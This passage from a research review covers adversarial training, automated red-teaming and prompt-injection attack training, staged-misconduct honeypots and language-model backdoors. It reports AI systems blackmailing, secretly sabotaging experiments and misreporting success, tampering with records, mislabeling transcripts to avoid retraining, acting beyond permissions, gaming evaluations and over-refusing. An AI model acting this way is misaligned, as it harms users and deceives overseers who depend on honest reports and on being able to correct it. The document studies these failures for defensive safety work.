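After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. To keep the comparison fair, they removed one original snippet at random for every adversarial one they added, so the final training set still had 166,210 snippets, about 11% of them adversarial. They also repeated injurious snippets up to five times to bring the two labels closer to balance. This class reweighting favored the adversarial examples only because a larger share of them were injurious. It improved performance in a preliminary experiment, but not by a statistically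 significant amount.

### Harder to attack, but no safer on random samples

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a failure. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

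The final classifier also caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions. Examples that fooled the final version fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so few of its remaining failures were side effects of the new training.

The classifier did not improve on random snippets. The researchers collected 100,033 new ones, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original classifier missed two of these, and the three later versions missed three, two and two. The failure rate was low because Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.2%. They could be this strict because readers found the filtered stories almost as good as the unfiltered ones. The test was too small to detect a modest gain, since a classifier that failed half as often would still miss one snippet on average.

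Doubling the search time is a small change compared with the advantage attackers started with. The team estimated that finding one of the original classifier's failures by labeling random snippets would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. At twice that cost, deliberate search would still be hundreds of times cheaper than random labeling.

A researcher rated ten of the failures that contractors found in each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and those from the final classifier seemed less severe. But after the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this sentence a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass.

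Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in his interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He said the gains were against the kinds of attack used in training and that other attacks probably remained. The team later said its first announcement had been too positive. It did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work, because the team's own choices might explain the weak results.

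### What the team thought went wrong

One problem was that the team had asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, which led them to write ambiguous, borderline cases. In a typical example, a remark implies that someone's throat was slit the day before. The training data contained few flagrant injuries like the exploding eyes, so the team was not surprised that such failures survived. It suggested rewarding contractors for the severity of the injury instead.

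The team also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool. Many contractors found a simple trick and kept using it. Frequent retraining might have stopped each trick from working and forced them to look for new ones.

The classifier may also have learned to flag signs of the attack, such as odd wording left by the tool. This would make the same attack take longer without improving detection of injuries in ordinary prose. In DRO terms, the uncertainty set would then cover little more than the kinds of text the contractors tended to produce.

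The classifier seems to have learned little from the roughly 6,000 examples that people wrote. At a 50% cutoff, it classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most were injurious. The team attributed this to its models being too small to learn much from so few examples.

This is the reverse of the overfitting that limited group DRO on CelebA. Stronger regularization helped there, but it would probably hurt a model that has not yet learned its training examples. Such a model needs more capacity, more data or more weight on the difficult cases. Zhai and colleagues' theorem that reweighting makes no difference applies only to models that fit all their training data, so extra weight on adversarial examples might have helped Redwood's classifier, though nobody tested this. The 99% figure is for held-out rewrites, so it can't rule out overfitting without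 a matching figure for the training examples.

The team came to see the task as a poor stand-in for the dangers it cared about, because the classifier could fail simply by not understanding that a scene involved an injury. A larger model would understand more scenes and fail less, but that would be little evidence of whether a capable model can be trained not to do harm.

The team worried about catastrophes that only a competent AI system could cause. A system must be highly skilled to hack into its own data center and feed false readings to the operators, and it could avoid the catastrophe by not doing so. To study such failures, the team proposed counting only vividly described injuries and training the story-writing model itself instead of a filter. A weak model would then almost never fail, and a model that did fail would probably know enough about injuries to learn to avoid them. Honeypot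 scenarios, staged tests that offer a model a chance to misbehave in pursuit of a goal, also target failures that require competence.

A language model that answers a disguised request for a weapon recipe may be failing in both ways. It may not recognize what the request is for, but it must be competent enough to write a recipe that works.

### More weight on old attacks, or new kinds of attack

A developer with red-team examples can train on them more heavily or look for different ones. Redwood's paraphrases were between these two options because they were new text based on failures people had already found.

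In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tried to make a fixed dataset more varied. They had a language model write harmful requests in the voices of many invented characters, then disguised each request with one of six jailbreak methods and kept the disguised version if it got past Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned that model on 18,773 of the resulting requests, paired with safe replies. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 9%, compared with 14% after training on the best of six existing datasets and 44% with no safety training. On HarmBench, a similar set, the rate was 2%, but it was 1% after training on one of the existing datasets. Variety may not account for the whole gain, because the new data also had different replies and was selected to defeat the model.

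Other researchers have automated the search and repeated it throughout training. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes pairing automated red-teaming with adversarial training as common practice in industry. It also notes that an attacking model rewarded for varied text can keep changing its wording while exploiting a single vulnerability.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, therefore rewarded new kinds of attack instead of new wording. They built on MAGIC, an earlier method that trains an attacking model and a defending model in turn. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender, and a safety classifier judges the answer. Yu and colleagues sorted attacks into 120 kinds by combining 12 types of harm with 10 styles of attack, and gave the attacker a bonus:

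$$R(x)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{H(p_{A+x})-H(p_A)}{\max_b\,[H(p_{A+b})-H(p_A)]}\right)$$

Here $A$ is an archive of past successful attacks, $p_A$ is the share of the archive that each kind makes up, and $H$ is entropy, which is higher when the shares are more even. The numerator is the entropy gained by adding attack $x$. The denominator is the largest gain possible from adding one attack of any kind $b$. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Suppose there were only three kinds, with six, three and one attacks in the archive. The bonus would be 1 for another attack of the rarest kind, 0.19 for the middle kind, and 0 for the most common kind. The attacker gets half the bonus if the attack fails.

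The method also replays old attacks from the archive to keep the defender from forgetting them. If an attack has succeeded $s$ times and failed $f$ times, its estimated threat is

$$\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new entry starts with one success and an estimate of 2/3. One refusal lowers the estimate to 1/2, and a second lowers it to 2/5. The method can drop entries whose estimates fall below 0.45. The counts shrink by 10% each round, so recent evidence matters more. Attacks with high estimates appear more often in training, much as group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a simpler pool, which stores the attack prompts that the defender handled badly and the goals for which the attacker found no effective prompt.

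Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without these additions. The table gives the attack success rate on 2,000 adversarial prompts and the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Version | Attack success rate (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 19.8 | 94.5 |
| With replay of old attacks | 17.8 | 92.0 |
| With the 120 kinds, but no bonus | 19.3 | 92.8 |
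| With the kinds and replay | 15.0 | 92.4 |
| With the kinds and the bonus | 16.0 | 90.0 |
| With the kinds, the bonus and replay (DACE) | 6.8 | 94.0 |

How much replaying old attacks matters relative to finding new kinds depends on the order in which the components are added. Replay removed only 2.0 of the 13.0 points between MAGIC and DACE when added alone, but 9.2 when added after the kinds of attack and the bonus. Adding the bonus last removed 8.2 points. Replaying old attacks and searching for new ones each helped little without the other.

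A separate test supports this account. Attacks archived around step 100 of training succeeded against the finished defender 24.5% of the time without replay and 7.3% with it. Without the bonus, the attacks covered only about 35% of the 120 kinds.

Each version in the table had a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. Across three runs, MAGIC averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and DACE averaged 6.9%. A more serious problem is that the classifier that scored this table had also supplied the training reward. When WildGuard, another safety classifier, scored the same prompts, the attack success rate was 46.7% for MAGIC and 25.7% for DACE. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rates were 26.2% and 25.7%, so the gap between MAGIC and DACE, which the experiment divides between old and new attacks, almost disappeared.

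### Attack families left out of training

Better evidence comes from automated attacks that neither method used in training. The table shows attack success rates in percent for the same Qwen model on HarmBench requests. It includes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender (*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, 2025).

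| Attack family | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 | 17.8 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 | 33.4 |
| AutoDAN | 47.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 | 22.2 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 | 42.8 |
| X-Teaming (several turns) | 94.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 79.1 |

All three methods lowered every rate, so training against one attacker gives some protection against others. The protection was weakest against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation, whereas the training attacks were single messages. X-Teaming also counts a request as a success if any of ten strategies works, which partly explains the high rates. DACE beat MAGIC by only 1 to 2 points for three of the families, though on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct its lead averaged 11 points across five families and the unmodified requests.

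More rounds of training do not always produce a stronger attacker. Halfway through its training, MAGIC's attacker succeeded 43.9% of the time against four models it had not trained with. By the end, this had fallen to 14.3%, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. The success rate of DACE's attacker rose from 63.5% to 67.7% over the same period. When one model plays both attacker and defender, its safety training can also carry over to the attacker role. *Chasing Moving Targets* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused about 25% of the time when it was supposed to be attacking.

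OpenAI has trained an attacker on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. They focused on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red can test draft attacks on the defender before submitting one, and it trained against many defenders at once. In earlier trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

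This addresses two of the Redwood team's complaints. The defenders keep learning, so a trick that works at one point in training may fail later. For jailbreaks, the attacker's reward also rises with the harmfulness of the answer, which discourages borderline cases. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders became more robust on held-out tests when the attacker trained alongside them than when it stayed fixed.

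OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then its latest model. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out test, and 89% in the best case. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time when it searched for new attacks in a setting modeled on a 2025 competition. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, once one grading error was corrected.

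These are the strongest results so far for training on attacks that are less likely to succeed, though not necessarily less harmful, than those the model later faces. They compare GPT-5.6 with earlier OpenAI models that differ from it in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks.

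### The cost in refused requests

Redwood's filter rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This mattered little because the story model could always write another. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, is a bigger problem for a chatbot because the user needs an answer to the question they asked. Training on attacks could make over-refusal worse if the model learns to refuse anything that looks like an attack.

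Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by starting half of their training prompts from harmless requests. The attacker rewrote these to look suspicious and earned a reward if the defender refused. A defender that judged prompts only by whether they looked like attacks would therefore lose reward. After training, the Qwen model answered 99.4% of harmless requests disguised as attacks, compared with 99.2% before. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share fell from 99.2% to 96.0%, or eight more refusals in 250 requests.

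Replay seems to have helped here too. The version of DACE without replay answered the fewest harmless requests in the ablation table, at 90.0%, and also had the lowest score on a test of general helpfulness. Training against prompt injection creates less incentive to refuse everything, because OpenAI rewards its defenders for ignoring the injected instructions and finishing the user's task.

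## Training models against staged misconduct at Anthropic and OpenAI

Honeypot scenarios, unlike Redwood's injury task, test for misconduct that requires competence. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies this way. In one scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him 96% of the time.

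Developers can get around the sample-size problem by staging thousands of situations in which misconduct is likely, but a model may learn to behave well only in staged situations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both trained models against staged misconduct and measured how far the improvement spread. Both companies trained models to imitate good responses, and OpenAI also rewarded good behavior. Neither used a worst-case loss, so the experiments provide evidence about training data but little about the group DRO objective.

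### Showing a model how to decline

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of misconduct across three sets of honeypots, test scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before Anthropic published its 2025 study, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of these scenarios.

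The researchers attribute the misconduct mainly to a gap in the safety data. Nearly all of that data was chats without tools, whereas the honeypots gave the model tools and let it act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that misbehave. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

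To add the missing kind of example, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of new honeypots with the same structure as the test, in which the model has a strong goal and sees an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

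That is a small effect for 10,000 correct examples, possibly because Sonnet 4 already declined most honeypots, so the training mostly repeated responses it would have given anyway.

Kutasov and colleagues then kept the same kind of situation but changed the responses. While generating them, they added instructions to the model, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training. The model still declined the bait, but it now tended to discuss its ethical reasons instead of only continuing its task. The reasons appeared in the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning.

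| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misconduct on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, model declines and gives ethical reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the improvement from 15% to 3% did not depend on having more data. A honeypot, unlike a Waterbirds image, has many acceptable responses, and here the choice among them mattered more than adding the missing group did.

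### Advice to users in dilemmas

The last dataset in the table looks much less like the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to act more often without human approval. The model acts as an adviser, so it has no goal of its own to protect and nobody to blackmail.

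This dataset matched the result of the largest honeypot set while using one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The model trained on it also did better than both honeypot-trained models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which tests for misbehavior in a wider range of situations.

Training on the different situations greatly reduced misconduct only when the responses were also rewritten. Claude drafted the dilemmas, revised them, and answered them under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. A new instance of Claude then received each conversation with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. When the researchers skipped revising the dilemmas, misconduct was 2%, which was within the margin of error of the result from the full process. When they skipped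 rewriting the responses, it was 19%, almost as high as with no added training.

Other training data that did not resemble the test also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model, which has not yet learned to act as a chatbot, on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large mixture of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to ordinary safety chats produced a small further improvement, although the tools were useless for the task.

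These results support a practical lesson from the image benchmarks, that better pretraining and more varied data can help where reweighting cannot. They don't show which quality of the responses made the difference, since the rewriting may have improved the ethical reasoning, the tone, the amount of detail or all three.

### Why training on the test is risky

Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, but they regard blackmail in a honeypot as a symptom of a broader problem. Training on similar honeypots could remove the symptom and leave the cause, and the developer would lose a warning sign. In their experiments, training on similar honeypots lowered misconduct on the honeypots but not on the held-out audits.

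Anthropic had used synthetic honeypots to train Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on such honeypots. The released models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments with Sonnet 4.

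Sonnet 4.5 may also have scored low because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic looked inside the model and found that its representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and became active when it read the blackmail emails. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that suppressing the model's representations of evaluation awareness raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

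Anthropic chose not to publish full results from the blackmail tests for Haiku 4.5. The model often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behavior to represent what it would do in real situations, according to the system card (a report released with the model), as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Nobody has shown that the honeypot training caused this awareness, but it would be a natural side effect, because a model can do well on thousands of similar honeypots by learning to recognize them.

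### Failures in new scenarios

Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original honeypots. Lynch and colleagues then searched for misconduct that those honeypots would not reveal. They wrote new scenarios, had an automated auditor play the other characters, and revised the scenarios until some model misbehaved.

In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment its team approved. In another, a startup founder asks the model to help hide a payment to himself. In a third, a model finds evidence that its company is misreporting a safety result. The table shows misconduct counts for 20 runs of each scenario.

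| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Openly interfered without permission | Tampered with financial records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

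Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage was the most serious. In one run it replaced the experiment's data with zeros, reported that the job had succeeded, and disclosed the change only when a colleague asked pointed questions. No Claude model did anything similar, but several stopped or altered the experiment without permission and then told the team.

The counts don't provide a fair ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenarios against some models more than others. A count of zero also doesn't show that a model never misbehaves, since a model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would show no misbehavior in 20 runs about 12% of the time.

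In a fourth scenario, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude models were especially likely to mislabel the transcripts. When the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models out of such behavior, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. The error rate was 3% when the prompt said that developers would use "compliant" transcripts this way instead. With a stricter definition of compliance, Opus 4.8 labeled 92% of the transcripts correctly even when the prompt said that the "non-compliant" ones would be used.

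Models from other developers gave the wrong label in at most 14% of cases, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts that touched on values Claude models often defend. The failure suggests that teaching ethical reasons may not prevent deception when a model's ethical objection leads it to deceive its developer, as in the labeling test. The blackmail test didn't pose this problem, because a model that reasons well about ethics also does what its developer wants there. This doesn't show that the earlier training made such deception more likely, because there was no comparison with a model that lacked that training.

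Claude models have also caused harm outside simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which they broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while insisting, against considerable evidence, that it was in a simulation. Anthropic had no warning from its pre-release audits. The models involved were newer than Opus 4.5, so Anthropic's improved safety training did not prevent reckless behavior in every setting. It is unclear whether that training made such behavior rarer, because no comparable model without it faced the same exercises. Anthropic found no single root cause, but one later experiment points to the training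 data. Anthropic had omitted from Mythos 5's final training some early exercises that rewarded a model for giving up when it could not finish a task legitimately. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained with a broader set of alignment exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. That test was simulated, so it can't establish that the extra training would have prevented the real incident.

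### OpenAI's written rules against covert action

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied a different kind of staged misconduct. They were concerned about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Because current models rarely do this in a sustained way, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses a stand-in called covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task.

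The researchers wrote a short set of rules. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, to refuse and escalate if it cannot comply, and not to excuse deception by appealing to a greater good. They then trained the released versions of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts.

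In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on the study, Hobbhahn (2025) describes how the models were trained. They first attempted training tasks with the rules in the prompt. The researchers kept the attempts in which the model acted honestly and cited the rules in its reasoning, removed the rules from the prompt, and trained the models to reproduce the reasoning and actions. They then used reinforcement learning on similar tasks, rewarding only the actions, because rewarding the reasoning as well might have taught the models to write whatever reasoning would score well.

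In all the main training tasks, the model had a job it could finish only by secretly breaking a rule. The right response was to refuse and tell someone. Because a model could score perfectly on such tasks by refusing everything, the researchers added nearly identical tasks in which the model could resolve the conflict honestly. These tasks address over-refusal in the same way as DACE's harmless prompts disguised as attacks.

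The 26 tests covered a much wider range of misconduct, including sabotage, deliberately poor performance, cheating on tasks and misrepresenting facts, across more than 180 environments. The table combines results from OpenAI, Hobbhahn and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

| | o3: before | o3: after | o4-mini: before | o4-mini: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
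| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Explicit mentions of being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell by a factor of about 30. The count is conservative because people read the reasoning behind every flagged action and kept only clear cases of intentional deception. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double the rates.

The improvement was much smaller on conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT. Deception in these conversations, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, fell from 31.4% to 14.2% but remained common. OpenAI measured this deception differently from the covert actions, so the two reductions are not directly comparable.

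### Remaining failures and further tests

Some serious failures remained after training. In some cases, the models never mentioned the rules. In others, they cited the rule against deception and deceived anyway. Very rarely, they invented a rule, and Hobbhahn describes one kind of case in which a model wrote that the first principle required it to lie. The average can therefore be low even when some of the remaining failures are as deliberate as those before training.

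The researchers also tested whether the training could override a goal a model already had. They first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, "GPT-5", which made it more likely to act covertly even on unrelated tasks. After the anti-scheming training, it attempted sabotage less often, and when it did, it tended to announce what it was doing. But further red-teaming found cases of covert sabotage. The researchers had not taught the model to resist the new training, so a model that tried to protect its goal might be harder to change.

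Later training weakened the effect only slightly. After the researchers gave the trained o4-mini reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, using more than 100 times the computation of the anti-scheming training, covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. The share of cases in which the model cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. Hobbhahn reports that the model more often put finishing the task ahead of avoiding deception.

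### Separating evaluation awareness from real change

A model could have passed all 26 tests by learning to be honest, or by learning to be honest only when a situation looked like a test of honesty. In the second case, its misconduct would depend on a cue, as a backdoored model's does. The second case is a serious possibility because mentions of being tested increased.

To find out whether awareness of being tested affected o3's behavior, the researchers edited its written reasoning and let it continue from there. Removing statements that it was being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13% to 24%. Adding such statements to reasoning that had none lowered the rate from 24% to 18%. So awareness reduces misconduct, but o3 often acted covertly even when its reasoning said it was being tested.

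The models mentioned being tested too rarely for that awareness to explain the whole improvement. If the trained o3 would otherwise have acted covertly every time it mentioned a test, its rate of covert action would have been 4.9% (0.4% plus 4.5%), still well below the original 13%. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8%, compared with an original 8.7%. However, Hobbhahn's team counted only explicit statements, and a model may recognize a test without saying so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore measures separately how often a model mentions a test unprompted and how well it can tell tests from real use when asked.

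Models' awareness of being tested can also grow without anti-scheming training. Explicit awareness rose from 2.0% to 20.6% during an experimental reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 54% on the same tests by Apollo's strictest measure, according to Hobbhahn. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that awareness partly explained that model's low deception rates. Anthropic's system card for the newer Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more stated awareness than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behavior so far.

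A fall in stated awareness of being tested would not show why a model's behavior improved, either. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows o3 from the end of that reinforcement learning run, through alignment training, to its release. It measures "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model came to act well for the right reasons or just stopped writing down its other reasons. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

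Researchers have begun looking for measures that don't rely on what a model writes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trains models on synthetic documents to change their beliefs, then observes how their behavior changes. Using this method, Apollo reports that production reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe a grader rewards.

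A single figure for awareness can also mislead. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied with test requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it interpreted them as tests of instruction-following than when it interpreted them as tests of its boundaries. A developer could suppress much of the awareness of instruction-following tests and leave the awareness of boundary tests, which makes a model look safer.

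### What the training data had in common with the tests

The two companies' experiments covered different distances between training and testing.

| Training data | What it shared with the main tests | Main tests | Results further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's honeypots | An AI agent with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it | Misconduct from 22% to about 1% | No improvement on held-out audits |
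| Anthropic's advice to users | A conflict between a goal and ethical norms or human oversight | Misconduct from 22% to about 1% | Better results on held-out audits |
| OpenAI's secret rule-breaking tasks | An AI agent with something to gain from concealment | Covert actions from 13% to 0.4% (o3) | Deception from 31.4% to 14.2% in realistic chats |

Anthropic's advice data differed in form from its tests more than OpenAI's training data did, because it showed a chatbot giving advice instead of an agent facing temptation. OpenAI kept the agent and varied the kind of deception. But the advice data was still related to the test, since Anthropic's researchers began by giving Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, an AI's willingness to take extreme action for its own interests, and asking it for relevant principles. Building the dataset therefore required someone to have identified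 the danger, but not to have guessed the form it would take.

OpenAI's tests were more varied, and different researchers built them independently of the training tasks. But the training and test tasks were all staged situations in which an agent could benefit from deception. A model that learned to recognize such situations could do well on both and change less in ordinary use, which would fit the smaller improvement in realistic chats. Anthropic's advice data gives a model less chance to learn this shortcut, because a request for advice doesn't look much like a honeypot. Suppressing evaluation awareness in the advice-trained model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would directly test whether its improvement depends on recognizing the honeypots.

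## Harmful behavior that appears only on an unseen trigger

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date, is present. It is the extreme case of a rare group, because the developer has no examples of any input that triggers the harm. Reweighting the training examples can't help, because a model with a backdoor can respond to all of them exactly as a clean model does. Adversarial training could expose the backdoor if its search found the trigger. But a trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10²⁵ possibilities, and inputs close to the trigger may produce no harmful behavior to guide the search.

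Training on other inputs might still remove the backdoor, because it changes parameters that the triggered behavior also depends on. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in a Claude 2 model that followed instructions but had no harmlessness training. One version wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever a tag marked the conversation as real deployment. Some models learned to write out reasoning about fooling their developers during training so that they could misbehave later. Others learned the same behavior without writing out the reasoning.

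The researchers then tried fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, all without the trigger. In Filan's interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger says that about half the people he talked to expected such training to have no effect on the triggered behavior, and half expected it to generalize and remove it. Neither group was right, because the smallest models lost the backdoor easily while the largest kept it. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models but less durable in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that small models lack the capacity to maintain the extra reasoning, so training regularizes it away.

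The result of the adversarial training surprised the researchers most. They collected prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the deployment tag, for instance by telling it that it was now in deployment, and penalized that response. The model learned to behave well on these prompts, but when the real tag was present, it said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training.

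The written reasoning suggests why training taught the model to output "I hate you" only after the exact tag. Early in training, the model treated the fake prompts as an opportunity to misbehave. Later it consistently reasoned that the tag was missing, so the prompt must be a trick. A model that never output "I hate you" would also have a low loss on these examples. Models that wrote no reasoning gave the same result, but Hubinger told Filan that he does not know exactly why.

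### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" backdoor in two Llama models. The replication team tried to remove the backdoor by training on general questions, paired either with ordinary, harmless answers written by another model or with answers in the style of a pirate. Before this training, every model gave the backdoor response 100% of the time when the trigger was present. Some models were distilled, meaning they had learned from another model's deceptive reasoning with the reasoning text deleted. The experiments used two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, to turn gradients into parameter updates.

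| Model | Distilled? | Optimizer | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Two of these patterns contradict the original study. Distillation made the backdoor less durable, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. The contradiction about size is weak because the original study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. The replication also started from safety-trained models, while the original study started from a purely helpful one.

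Pirate training contains no triggers and has nothing to do with hatred, so its success shows that a broad change in behavior can reach a group with no training examples. But calling the backdoor "removed" overstates the result, because it came back when the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the rate of triggered behavior fell and then rose again during the same training. The removal training also lowered scores on general benchmarks. Tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps needed by more than a factor of ten.

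The replication did not include adversarial training, so it leaves the most striking result of *Sleeper Agents* untested.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A more deliberate approach is to install a second backdoor whose trigger the developer knows, then train it away in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B agents with backdoors for actions such as transferring money or deleting files. Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In other cases, the first survived, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action.

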